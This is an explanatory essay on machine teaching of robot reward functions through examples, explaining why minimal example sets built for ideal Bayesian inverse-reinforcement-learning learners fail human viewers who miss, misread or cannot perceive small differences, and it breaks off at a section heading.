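# Why minimal example sets designed for ideal Bayesian learners fail human observers

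## How a robot picks the fewest examples that identify its objective

A robot that plans its own actions usually does so with an objective, also called a reward function, which scores every course of behaviour open to it. The robot then takes the course with the best score. People who ride in the robot, work beside it or have to certify it need some grasp of this objective to predict what it will do, often in situations where they have never watched it. Showing them examples of its behaviour is one way to convey the objective. Viewers have limited patience, so researchers have looked for the smallest set of examples that is enough, which depends on who is watching. They usually assume an ideal Bayesian learner, who holds a belief over all the objectives the robot might have and updates it without error after each example. A minimal set is the smallest one that leads this learner to the right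 objective. People don't reason this perfectly, and a minimal set has no extra examples to make up for the difference.

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) doubt that it would be enough for the robot to print out its numerical objective instead of showing examples. People can struggle to work out the best behaviour from a numerical objective, particularly when it has many parts, or parts that are hard to define, such as how aggressive a driver is.

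### The robot, the viewer and the inference between them

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, set the problem up for a self-driving car. The car's objective is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as distance to other cars or progress along the road, and its weight is the number that fixes how much it counts. A whole course of behaviour from start to finish is a trajectory, written $\xi$, and its score is

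$$w^\top \phi(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi),$$

where $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the way (with later moments discounted, in most versions). The linear form costs little generality, because a single feature can be as complicated as the designer likes.

An environment is one situation in which the robot acts. For the car, it consists of the lanes, the paths of the other cars and the starting position. In a given environment, the weights determine the optimal trajectory. A car that puts a lot of weight on keeping its distance will brake and merge behind a neighbour, while one that puts most of its weight on progress will speed up and cut in. On an empty road both cars change lanes in the same way, so a viewer can't tell them apart. Since the objective determines how the robot behaves in each environment, the teacher only chooses which environments to show.

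In this set-up, the viewer knows the features but not their weights. Huang and colleagues require only an implicit sense of the trade-offs, enough to anticipate how the robot will act in new environments. The viewer doesn't have to write down the formula or score a manoeuvre correctly.

The viewer has to reason backwards from the robot's behaviour to its weights. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) formalises this by inferring an objective from behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour serves it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it as a way for machines to acquire skills from observed behaviour. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that the person does the inferring and the robot chooses what to show. The model assumes that people infer the weights this way and then, as Lee and colleagues spell out, plan with them to predict what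 the robot will do next.

Ng and Russell also pointed out that any given behaviour is optimal for many objectives, including useless ones such as an objective that scores everything zero, which is why the choice of examples matters. Doubling every weight leaves every choice the same, so behaviour can reveal how the features trade off against each other but not the overall scale of the weights. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at 1.

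### The ideal learner

The ideal learner handles this ambiguity by elimination. It starts with a list of candidate objectives, all equally likely, and gives an example $\xi$ in environment $E$ the likelihood

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w^\top\phi(\xi) \ge w^\top\phi(\xi') \text{ for every trajectory } \xi' \text{ possible in } E,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these likelihoods, one per example. If any example is less than optimal under a candidate objective, that example's likelihood is 0 and the candidate is permanently ruled out. The remaining candidates all have a likelihood of 1 for every example, so the uniform prior leaves them equally probable. If five remain, each has probability one fifth. The robot can therefore raise the learner's belief in the true objective only by ruling out wrong ones.

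This learner gains nothing from seeing an example twice, because every remaining candidate objective already gives that example a likelihood of 1. An example is also redundant if earlier ones have ruled out every candidate it would eliminate. The size of a difference doesn't matter either, since a candidate is eliminated if it scores the example even slightly below some other trajectory. The learner compares the example with every trajectory the environment allows, including ones nobody has pointed out. Huang and colleagues chose this learner as their starting point, but they note that people have no direct access to the exact state of the world and cannot necessarily tell a perfectly optimal trajectory from a very slightly worse one.

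The robot chooses examples greedily, each time adding the environment that most increases the modelled viewer's belief in the true objective. It stops at ten examples, or earlier if no further environment helps. For the ideal learner in the driving study, it stopped after one. Greedy choice works well here because an example eliminates the same candidate objectives whenever it appears, so showing it later can never eliminate more than showing it earlier.

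### From an example to a constraint on the weights

A list of candidates is convenient for calculation, but the weights can in principle take any values, and the geometry of that larger space is what later algorithms exploit. Lee and colleagues use a delivery robot that has to bring a package to its destination across a grid, and that may find mud in the way. Suppose the direct route takes $L$ steps and crosses one patch of mud, and the robot instead goes round by a route two steps longer. If this was optimal, the detour scored at least as well as the crossing:

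$$(L+2)\,w_{\text{step}} \;\ge\; L\,w_{\text{step}} + w_{\text{mud}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\text{mud}} \le 2\,w_{\text{step}}.$$

Steps have a negative weight, so the inequality means that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. The crossing is the counterfactual, the alternative that the learner compares with the example. In the space of possible weights, the boundary $w_{\text{mud}} = 2w_{\text{step}}$ is a flat surface through the origin, and the example rules out everything on one side of it, leaving a half-space.

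Every other counterfactual works the same way. An example $\xi$ and an alternative $\xi'$ give the constraint $w^\top(\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi')) \ge 0$, and the learner keeps the weights that satisfy all of these constraints. Those weights form a cone with its tip at the origin. A large environment has too many alternative trajectories to enumerate, so in practice the algorithms go through the states that the example visits, swap in one different action at each, let the robot behave optimally from there on, and use the resulting differences in feature totals as the constraints.

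Apply the same construction to everything the robot would do, from every state, and the cone that comes out is the behavioural equivalence class: the set of all objectives under which that same behaviour is optimal. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute one for a grid of six cells in two rows of three. The robot's goal is the top left cell. The top middle cell is grey and the others are white. Starting from the top right, the robot goes down and around through the bottom row rather than straight across the grey cell. With $w_0$ for white, $w_1$ for grey and a discount factor of 0.9, all the comparisons boil down to two:

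$$w_0 \le 0, \qquad w_1 \le 2.539\,w_0.$$

White cells have a zero or negative reward (if it were positive, the robot would linger to collect it), and grey cells carry a penalty at least about two and a half times as large. Any weights within these limits produce the same behaviour on the grid, except for degenerate objectives that score all cells alike, so a learner who infers the wrong weights within these limits still predicts the robot correctly there. Examples can "identify" an objective only in the sense that they narrow it to this class of weights, which is all that prediction requires.

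How much an example reveals depends heavily on where it starts. A single example starting from the top right shows the whole class, because that is the only start from which the robot has a reason to cross grey. Brown and Niekum also draw an example from a different start, which is just as optimal but doesn't rule out grey and white having the same reward.

### Teaching dimension, and its extension to behaviour

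The search for the smallest sufficient set is older than its use in robotics. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a report whose journal version came out in 1995, study a teacher who wants to convey a concept, meaning a rule that sorts items into positive and negative. The teacher shows labelled items until the target is the only concept in a known class that fits them all. The teaching dimension of the class is the number of items this takes for the hardest concept in it, when the teacher chooses as well as possible:

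$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|,$$

where $\mathcal{T}(c)$ is the collection of example sequences that fit $c$ and nothing else in $C$.

Six labelled points are enough to identify a rectangle on a grid with sides parallel to the axes, however large the grid is: two opposite corners, labelled as inside, and four neighbouring points just beyond the sides, labelled as outside. Other classes require many more examples. Goldman and Kearns construct one with a concept that accepts everything and many others that each reject exactly one item. To teach the first concept, the teacher has to go through the items one at a time, because each eliminates only one rival.

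*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how choosing examples well reduces the number a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth. It needs on the order of a thousand randomly chosen points, or about ten if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give it only two points, one just below the threshold and one just above.

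Goldman and Kearns wanted to prevent teacher and learner from cheating by agreeing on a code, so they required the examples to work for any consistent learner, meaning one whose conclusion fits every example it has seen. This makes the examples highly robust to differences among consistent learners, but the guarantee doesn't cover a learner who misreads an example and settles on a conclusion that contradicts it.

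They also proved that finding the shortest teaching sequence is the same problem as minimum set cover. Each example covers the wrong concepts it rules out, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together cover all the wrong concepts. Minimum set cover is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. (Shinohara and Miyano independently obtained a similar result on the problem's difficulty.) However, a greedy method that always picks the example covering the most uncovered concepts gets within a logarithmic factor of the smallest set. In any smallest set, each example rules out at least one wrong concept that no other example in the set rules out, because otherwise the teacher could leave it out.

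Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended this work from classification to sequential decisions, with a learner that uses IRL. They represent the learner's uncertainty as the volume of weight space that lies within all the half-spaces. They estimate this volume by sampling random points and counting those that satisfy every constraint, and they greedily add the trajectory that shrinks it most.

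The algorithm was tested on four navigation tasks on two small maps. It chose one example for each of the two single-goal tasks. When both kinds of terrain carried the same penalty, it started the robot at the farthest spot from which two routes were equally long. When one terrain carried a much larger penalty, it moved the start to a spot where the short route across that terrain and the long route over the other had nearly equal total penalties. These examples are informative because a slightly different objective would have changed the robot's choice of route. That choice probably also looks almost arbitrary to anyone who cannot add up the penalties exactly. The two-goal tasks needed more than one example, since a single trip to one goal could equally come from an objective of avoiding the other. Reaching similar performance with randomly chosen starts took about 16 times as many examples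 on the single-goal tasks and about 8 times as many on the two-goal tasks.

People do not often come up with such sets on their own. Cakmak and Lopes had 80 online participants act as teachers on these tasks, ten per task and condition. Five of the 40 who got no special instructions gave an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who first read a short explanation of what makes an example informative.

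### The SCOT algorithm

Brown and Niekum found that shrinking the volume is the wrong goal. A small remaining volume does not guarantee correct behaviour, so someone has to tune the stopping threshold for each new environment. Volumes are also hard to estimate when there are many features. The algorithm also mismeasures uncertainty when the robot has two equally good actions in some state and the examples show both. The learner then gets two opposite inequalities, which together make an equation. The weights that satisfy it form a flat sheet with no volume, so the algorithm reports zero uncertainty even though the sheet may contain many different objectives.

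Their replacement, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works directly with the behavioural equivalence class. It identifies the half-spaces that bound the class, then looks for the fewest examples that yield all of them.

1. Compute the robot's optimal behaviour under its true weights, and the feature totals that follow from taking each possible action in each state.
2. Turn every comparison between an optimal action and an alternative into a half-space. The intersection is the behavioural equivalence class.
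3. Drop the redundant constraints. For each constraint in turn, take it away and use linear programming to check whether the remaining ones still enforce it. If they do, it stays out.
4. Run the optimal behaviour from every possible starting state to get a pool of candidate examples, and list the half-spaces that each one yields.
5. Pick the example that covers the most constraints still uncovered, cross those off, and repeat until none are left.

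The algorithm solves the computationally demanding planning problem only once, in step 1, and never has to simulate a learner. Steps 3 and 5 keep the example set small. Step 3 deletes any constraint that the others already imply, and step 5 scores each example only on constraints that earlier picks haven't covered. Neither step allows for a constraint that would be worth covering twice.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids, each with eight features, using single moves as examples. The volume method, even with ten million random points per estimate, took almost three hours and stopped at an average of 8.5 moves. A learner trained on those moves acted wrongly in 18.6% of states. SCOT took about a second and chose an average of 17.2 moves, which reduced the learner's error rate to 0.7%. With about the same number of randomly picked moves, the error rate was 10.1%.

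When Brown and Niekum ran SCOT without step 3, leaving the redundant constraints in, the set grew to 66.7 moves and the error was 0.6%. The nearly fifty extra examples had essentially no effect on the error, and Brown and Niekum attributed the tiny difference to random variation in the learner's sampling. On this evidence, pruning does not make the learner less accurate. However, the learner was a Bayesian IRL program with its confidence parameter set to 100, which makes it treat the examples as almost perfectly optimal. The experiment did not test whether extra examples are equally unhelpful to a person.

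### Which learner the guarantee is for

SCOT always terminates in a finite environment, and the examples it chooses define exactly the same region of weights as the robot's complete behaviour. A learner whose estimate falls anywhere sensible in that region loses nothing by acting on it. The set is best thought of as close to minimal, because greedy cover is an approximation. Brown and Niekum state the bound as a factor of $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63. That is the classic figure for how much a greedy method covers with a fixed number of picks. For the number of picks needed to cover everything, Goldman and Kearns cite a logarithmic factor.

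The bound requires error-free examples and a learner that enforces every half-space, meaning that it concludes from each observed action that the action was at least as good as every alternative. Brown and Niekum prove that three standard IRL methods do this when the examples are error-free. Bayesian IRL ordinarily gives a slightly worse action a slightly lower probability, so the proof takes the learner's confidence in the examples to infinity. In that limit, it becomes an ideal learner, which assigns zero likelihood to the examples under any objective that makes an observed action suboptimal. Brown and Niekum suggest that showing people a few maximally informative examples could be "a simple yet powerful way to convey intention", but none of their experiments involved people.

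Zhu and colleagues use a line-fitting example to show how a mismatch between the assumed and the actual learner affects what is learned. A teacher wants to convey a slope of exactly 1 with a single data point, to a learner that pulls its estimates towards zero. The teacher assumes the pull has strength 1 and chooses the optimal point for that learner, exaggerating it just enough to offset the pull. If the strength is actually 2, the same point leaves the learner with a slope of two thirds.

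Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even an ideal learner with unlimited feedback from one environment may be unable to identify the objective. If the trajectories possible in that environment never vary some combination of features, no example from it can reveal that combination's weight, and a wrong objective may fit every example and still fail in another environment. Their successor to SCOT therefore chooses environments first, by greedy cover, and then the feedback within them. On a family of 50 small grid worlds, it needed examples from only 4.3 environments on average. The learner was again a program, and the objective it learned produced no loss in held-out test worlds.

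In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) also uses half-spaces and behavioural equivalence classes to build lessons for people. Narayan still considers it an open question how best to teach people what a robot will do.

### A delivery robot that needs four examples

A small made-up example, modeled on Lee and colleagues' delivery robot, shows a minimal set in full, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud, and it gains 3 when it stops at a recharge station. Viewers know the penalty for a step, but not the penalty for mud or the gain from a station. They consider the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for each, which makes 16 candidate objectives. Each environment contains one patch of mud or one station, but not both.

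| Example | Environment | What the robot does | What follows | Values it rules out | Candidates left without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mud; the way round is 2 steps longer | Goes round | Mud costs at least 2 | Mud 1 | 2 |
| B | Mud; the way round is 4 steps longer | Crosses the mud | Mud costs at most 4 | Mud 5, 7 | 3 |
| C | Station; a visit takes 2 extra steps | Visits the station | Station gives at least 2 | Station 1 | 2 |
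| D | Station; a visit takes 4 extra steps | Passes it by | Station gives at most 4 | Station 5, 7 | 3 |

The ideal learner infers from A and B that the mud penalty is 3, and from C and D that the station is worth 3. Only one of the 16 candidates remains. If the teacher picks greedily, it picks B and D first because they eliminate the most candidates, and the learner's belief in the true objective rises from 1/16 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1.

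SCOT selects the same four examples. Suppose the pool also contains an environment in which the way around the mud is 6 steps longer. The robot crosses the mud there too, which shows that crossing mud is no worse than taking 6 extra steps. The bound of 4 from example B already implies this, so step 3 removes the constraint, and SCOT never selects an example that offers only this constraint. It would not select B a second time either, because the repeat would add no new constraint.

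If the weights could take any value, the four examples would fit every combination of a mud penalty between 2 and 4 and a station value between 2 and 4. These objectives form a square. As long as environments hold a single patch or a single station, and detours come in even numbers of steps, every objective inside the square produces the same behaviour as the robot's own, so the square is the behavioural equivalence class for this family of environments. Two patches of mud in a row, with a way round that is 6 steps longer, would split the class, because a robot with a penalty of 2.5 per patch crosses while one with a penalty of 3.5 goes round. This is a small example of Larian and colleagues' point. The ambiguity doesn't show up in the short list of candidates, since only one of the 16 lies in the square.

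The set needs four examples. Each environment concerns only one of the two unknowns, and one trajectory bounds that unknown from one side only. Since there are alternatives above and below the true value, 3, each unknown needs two bounds. Without A, mud may cost 1 or 3, and without B, it may cost 3, 5 or 7. The station examples work the same way. If any of the four is missing, or a viewer doesn't take it in, the other three can't supply its bound.

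## What one misread example does to a minimal set

Each example in a minimal set rules out at least one wrong objective that all the other examples leave possible. A viewer who misses an example will still consider that wrong objective possible alongside the true one. The two objectives lead to different behavior in at least the missed example's environment, because the robot's trajectory there isn't optimal under the wrong objective.

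Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a coded message, with the learner's method of inference as the decoder. Codes for noisy channels carry extra symbols so that the receiver can repair an error. A minimal set carries none, since its design treats anything extra as waste. (Strictly, this holds only for sets that really are the smallest. A greedy method such as SCOT can pick an example early on that its later picks make superfluous, so its sets may contain some slack by accident.)

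### Missing an example, or reading it backwards

In the earlier delivery robot example, the mud penalty is 3 and the station is worth 3. If a viewer looks away during example B, in which the robot crosses the mud although the way round is only 4 steps longer, they miss the upper limit B places on the mud penalty. Penalties of 3, 5 and 7 then all remain possible, with a probability of one third each. Asked what the robot does in B's environment, this viewer will give a probability of two thirds to the wrong route.

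Reading B backwards is worse. A viewer who thinks the robot went round will conclude that mud costs at least 4. Under the ideal learner's rule, this permanently eliminates 1 and 3, one of which is the true objective. The remaining candidates, 5 and 7, fit A, C and D, so the other examples don't reveal the mistake. Showing B again can't correct it, because the learner never restores an eliminated candidate. If the viewer reads B correctly the second time, that eliminates 5 and 7 too, and no candidate is left. Every likelihood product is then zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

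*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) develops a theory of teaching for learners who misread examples. It separates searching for the right concept from checking whether a given concept fits a given example. Most teaching theory assumes that the learner always checks correctly. People make mistakes, and a learner who discards concepts one at a time may permanently lose the right one through a single early mistake. The paper therefore also considers learners who discard nothing and, for instance, choose the concept that seemed to fit the most examples. Such a learner can never be certain, so the teacher aims for the learner to end up, with probability at least $p$, with a concept that agrees with the true one in at least a share $q$ of cases. For a fixed $p$ and $q$, a learner who makes more errors needs a larger set of examples.

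### What repetition buys

Consider first a viewer who sometimes misses an example but never reads one backwards. If the viewer misses each showing with probability $p$, independently of all the others, and the teacher shows each of $n$ indispensable examples $r$ times, the whole set gets through with probability

$$(1-p^r)^n.$$

If a viewer misreads each example with probability $p = 0.1$, they read all four delivery examples correctly with probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$. More than a third of viewers would therefore fail to rule out at least one wrong objective. If the teacher shows every example twice, the probability that a viewer reads each one correctly at least once rises to $0.99^4 = 0.961$.

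A viewer is more likely to miss at least one example in a larger minimal set. Assuming a miss rate of 0.1 per example, a viewer catches every example in a set of 17 indispensable ones, about the size that SCOT chose on average in its grid experiment, with a probability of only 0.17, or 0.84 if the teacher shows everything twice. Real viewers may do better or worse than this assumed rate.

Repetition also helps a viewer who sees every example but doesn't fully trust the conclusion. Suppose that this viewer's belief is graded. Behaviour that is optimal for a candidate objective has a likelihood of 0.9 under it, and behaviour that isn't has a likelihood of 0.1. Example A counts against a mud penalty of 1, and B counts against 5 and 7. After one showing of each, every wrong penalty is therefore one ninth as probable as the true one, and the same goes for the station. The belief in the true objective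 after $r$ showings of each example is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 3\,(1/9)^r}\right)^2.$$

The square is there because the viewer has to get both unknowns right.

| Showings of each example | Examples in total | Chance that all four get through, with independent misses | Graded learner's belief in the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.656 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.961 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.996 | 0.99 |

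The ideal learner reaches a belief of 1 after the first four examples and gains nothing from the rest. After the same four examples, the graded learner's belief is barely above 0.5.

Graded belief also lets the viewer recover from an error. If the viewer reads B backwards once and correctly once, the weight on every mud penalty is multiplied once by 0.9 and once by 0.1, so the two readings cancel and the viewer's beliefs are the same as if the teacher had never shown B. One more correct reading then has the same effect as a correct first reading would have had.

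Formal teaching theory has long allowed repeated examples, though for a different reason. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) defines a noisy teaching dimension over collections that may contain duplicates, where the noise comes from the world. To teach the bias of a coin to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, for example, the teacher has to show about 185 flips. A second flip adds information because it may come out differently. In B's environment, the delivery robot does the same thing every time, so a second showing helps only because of the viewer's limitations.

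### Errors that come back with every repeat

All these figures assume that errors are independent, so a viewer who missed B the first time still has a 90% chance of catching it the second time. That is plausible if the viewer glanced away, but much less plausible if the viewer never notices mud.

To this viewer, the robot in A walks two steps further than necessary for no reason, and in B it takes the direct route, as any robot would. If the viewer reasons like the ideal learner, A eliminates every objective they are considering, because none of them favours pointless steps. If their beliefs are graded instead, A counts equally against all of these objectives, so their beliefs don't change, even if they see A ten more times.

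Suppose one viewer in ten is like this and the other nine read everything perfectly. Each mud example still fails with one viewer in ten, so a teacher who only measures how often people miss an example can't tell this case from one where misses are independent. But repetition helps only when misses are independent. In that case, both mud examples get through to 81% of viewers after one showing and 98% after two. When the same people miss the mud every time, both examples get through to 90% of viewers after one showing, and repeating the set doesn't raise that figure.

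This viewer needs a contrast that draws attention to the mud. The teacher could show the map from A with the mud removed, where the robot takes the direct route, and then show A. The mud is the only difference between the two maps, so it is the obvious explanation for the detour. The mud-free map is redundant for the ideal learner because all 16 candidates predict the direct route there, so SCOT would never choose it. Redundant examples can therefore be either repeats or new maps like this one, and researchers who add examples to a minimal set need to report which kind they added.

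The same problem occurs with objectives that have more parts. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a dissertation that extends the driving study, describes a passenger who ignores one of the car's features, such as how hard it accelerates and brakes. The car's trajectory takes that feature into account, so it is often not optimal for an objective that leaves the feature out, even if that objective weighs all the others correctly. A passenger who strictly eliminates candidates will then reject the best objective available to them. Carefully chosen examples may make this more likely if the ignored feature affects what the car does in them.

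### Differences too fine to see

A viewer can look closely at every example, notice every feature and still fail, because the ideal learner eliminates a candidate even when an example falls only slightly short under it. The size of this shortfall is called the margin, and a minimal set may depend on margins too small for any person to detect.

In the threshold example of Zhu and colleagues, two points are enough to teach the threshold to any degree of precision. The more precise the lesson, the closer together the points have to be. If the points stand for shades of grey or the gaps between cars, a person will eventually see two identical items with different labels.

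In the driving study, the ideal learner's single example depends on small differences between trajectories. The robot could choose from 21,216 traffic environments, and the modelled viewer started with 1,000 candidate sets of weights. One example eliminated all the wrong candidates because, as Huang and colleagues explain, each one's optimal trajectory in that environment differed at least slightly from the robot's. A car's path can vary continuously, so a small change in the weights may shift it only slightly. An algorithm that counts every shift as a refutation will favour environments in which many candidates diverge a little over those in which a few diverge a lot.

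Repeating the example doesn't fix this. Someone who can't tell two paths apart in a video won't tell them apart on the third viewing either, unless they weren't paying attention before. The teacher has to find an environment in which the paths differ more.

Telle and colleagues also argue for choosing examples that the learner can check reliably. Suppose a teacher wants to teach "numbers ending in 7" to a learner who is also considering "prime numbers". The teacher can rule out the primes by showing 27 as a member or 13 as a non-member. Both work equally well for the ideal learner, but people sometimes take 27 for a prime and hardly ever make a mistake about 13, so 13 is the better example. In a small experiment, they taught divisibility to a language model, GPT-5-nano, with single numbers as examples. The model picked the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time when shown numbers it checked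 reliably. When the numbers were chosen without regard to reliability, it was often wrong more than half the time, and for some numbers it was always wrong. Reliable checking was less closely linked to picking the right divisor when the model had to combine two examples.

### Two ways to model an imprecise viewer

Huang and colleagues propose two fixes to the ideal learner, both of which replace the test of exact optimality with a distance between trajectories. Let $\xi$ be the trajectory that the viewer sees in environment $E$, and let $\xi_w$ be the trajectory that would be optimal in $E$ under candidate weights $w$. The further $\xi$ is from $\xi_w$, the more the example counts against $w$.

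The first repair, which they call the deterministic effect, eliminates a candidate only if the distance exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(\xi_w, \xi) \le \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second, the probabilistic effect, eliminates nothing and reduces belief gradually with distance:

$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto e^{-\lambda\, d(\xi_w,\, \xi)}.$$

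A large $\lambda$ describes a viewer who draws firm conclusions from small differences. Both versions need a measure of distance, and Huang and colleagues try three.

| Distance | Definition | What the modelled viewer can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $w^\top\phi(\xi_w) - w^\top\phi(\xi)$ | Trajectories with nearly the same score under the candidate |
| Euclidean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s^w_t - s_t \rVert_2$, the average gap between the two positions at each moment | Trajectories that look nearly the same |
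| Strategy | 0 if both trajectories follow the same strategy, $\infty$ if not | Any two trajectories of the same type, such as two ways of merging behind |

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose someone watching the delivery robot considers a mud penalty of 4.1. Under that penalty, the detour in B's environment beats the robot's actual crossing by only 0.1 points, so the reward distance between the two routes is 0.1, even though they look nothing alike on the map. If two cars merge behind the same neighbour but one leaves a slightly larger gap, their trajectories are close in Euclidean distance and identical in strategy. The reward distance models an observer who is bad at adding up scores, while the Euclidean distance models one with imperfect eyesight. Huang chose the Euclidean distance because it roughly matches how people judge similarity between positions, but it requires trajectories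 of equal length or some way of aligning them in time.

Two effects and three distances give five distinct models, not six, because a distance of 0 or $\infty$ gives the same result with either effect. The ideal learner is the deterministic model with the reward distance and $\tau = 0$. The probabilistic model with the reward distance has the same formula as maximum-entropy IRL. That is a standard method for learning from demonstrators who make mistakes, whereas here the viewer makes the mistakes and the robot makes none.

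Applying the models to the delivery robot shows why margin and repetition are separate problems. Under the deterministic model with the reward distance and $\tau = 1$, the viewer doesn't eliminate a mud penalty of 1, because it would favour crossing in A by exactly one point. B doesn't eliminate a penalty of 5, which also misses by one point, but it does eliminate 7, which misses by three. The station examples work the same way, so nine of the 16 candidates remain. Showing the set again eliminates no more candidates, because this viewer's likelihoods are all 0 or 1, like the ideal learner's.

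Environments with more at stake do help. For example, two environments could each have two patches of mud in a row, with a way round that is 4 steps longer in the first and 8 steps longer in the second. The robot goes round in the first and crosses in the second. If the penalty were 1 or 5, one of those choices would now be two points worse than the alternative, so the viewer eliminates both values. Doubling the stakes in the station environments also lets the viewer determine the station's value, so four examples are enough again.

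In the probabilistic model, doubling the stakes has the same effect as doubling the number of showings, since both double the exponent. With $\lambda = 1$, the original four examples raise belief in the true objective to 0.31, while either eight showings or four environments with doubled stakes raise it to 0.62. This equivalence depends on the model's assumption that people perceive differences in absolute points. If they judge a difference in proportion to the total, doubling all the stakes does not help them.

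All five models describe imprecise judgement, and none describes a viewer who misses an example altogether. Only the probabilistic models give any value to repeating an example.

The settings of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are also somewhat questionable. If $\tau$ is too large, hardly any example eliminates anything, and if it is too small, one or two examples are enough, as for the ideal learner. Huang and colleagues tried powers of ten from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ and kept the value that led the robot to show the most distinct examples, provided that the belief in the true objective rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. They reasoned that people can learn but are imprecise, and should therefore benefit from several examples. This is sensible, but it assumes that more examples help, and they didn't measure how imprecise people are.

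Later work on delivery robots measures imprecision differently. Narayan describes a model that tracks a set of possible beliefs about the weights. Each example divides the space of weights in two, as it does for the ideal learner. Beliefs on the consistent side gain credibility equally, while those on the other side lose it exponentially with their distance from the boundary. A belief just over the boundary therefore survives for a while. The model uses distance between weights, so it doesn't directly measure whether two trajectories look different to a person.

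### The case for keeping sets small

Showing more examples is meant to offset the ones viewers miss, but it takes time, and viewers tire and stop paying attention, which could itself raise the miss rate. Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's problem as a sum of two terms, one for how badly the learner ends up and one that penalizes the examples used. They note that the penalty need not be a simple count, since some examples are harder for a person to absorb than others. Two easy examples may therefore carry a smaller penalty than one subtle example.

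The four-example set is minimal for an ideal learner, but a set can also be minimal for a noisy one. The graded viewer of the delivery robot needs at least eight examples, two showings of each of the four, to reach a belief of at least 0.9 in the true objective. The teacher should repeat B and D first, because each counts against two wrong values. Those repeats raise the belief from 0.56 to 0.66 and then to 0.78. Repeating A and C as well brings it to 0.85 and then 0.93.

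Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, worked out this idea for teaching people to sort images into categories. Their modelled learner holds one hypothesis at a time, keeps it until an example contradicts it, and then jumps at random to another, favouring hypotheses that have fitted the examples so far. If a hypothesis $h$ gives an example $x$ the wrong label, its weight is multiplied by

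$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\, h(x)\, y}},$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the size of $h(x)$ is the hypothesis's confidence. A confident mistake therefore costs a hypothesis more than a marginal one, so the formula deals with margin as well as noise. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the learner becomes an eliminator.

The teacher wants the smallest set of examples that brings this learner's expected error below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Singla and colleagues prove that finding this set is NP-hard, as it is without noise. They also prove that a greedy method needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the smallest set for a somewhat stricter tolerance. The teacher can therefore still use small sets with guarantees despite the noise.

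It does require the teacher to know how noisy the learner is. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) study teachers who get this wrong. Their learner multiplies a hypothesis's score by $1-\eta$ whenever an example contradicts it. The ideal learner has $\eta = 1$, and the graded viewer above has $\eta = 8/9$. Small misjudgements of the learner's prior beliefs do limited damage, in proportion to their size. But however small the mistake about $\eta$, there are problems in which the learner's final error is at least one half, and others in which the set is far larger than necessary. These are worst cases, but in the paper's simulation, too, a teacher who overestimated $\eta$ could leave the learner with a high error.

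The delivery robot case is milder. A teacher who plans for likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 will stop after eight examples, expecting the viewer's belief to reach 0.93. If the viewer's likelihoods are actually 0.7 and 0.3, the belief reaches only 0.42, and the teacher would have to show each example five times to raise it above 0.9. If the viewer is ideal, four of the eight examples were unnecessary.

Devidze and colleagues found that most of the harm came from stopping at the wrong time, not from choosing the wrong examples. They suggest that the teacher check the learner's actual progress and stop when it is good enough. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) applies this approach to robots. The teacher tests viewers between examples, uses their answers to update its model of their beliefs, and chooses further examples to fill the gaps. A viewer who understood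 B the first time doesn't have to see it again, and one who never noticed the mud will presumably fail a test that depends on it. A fixed set can't adjust to each viewer like this, however well the teacher has modelled the average one.

In simulations from *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018), a teacher that adapted to the learner also did much better than one using set cover, even when the learner ignored its usual preferences 90% of the time and picked a hypothesis at random. However, the learner always picked from the hypotheses that fitted every example so far, so it never lost the true hypothesis by misreading an example.

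## Simulations with learners who are not ideal

A robot that can't test its viewers as it goes has to choose its examples using a single model of them. Simulations can measure how much a wrong model hurts learning. The researcher builds a set of examples for one kind of learner, gives it to a program that learns in a different way, and checks how close the program gets to the true objective. The researcher knows exactly how the program learns, so the cause of a failure is much easier to trace than with people.

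### Giving one learner's examples to another

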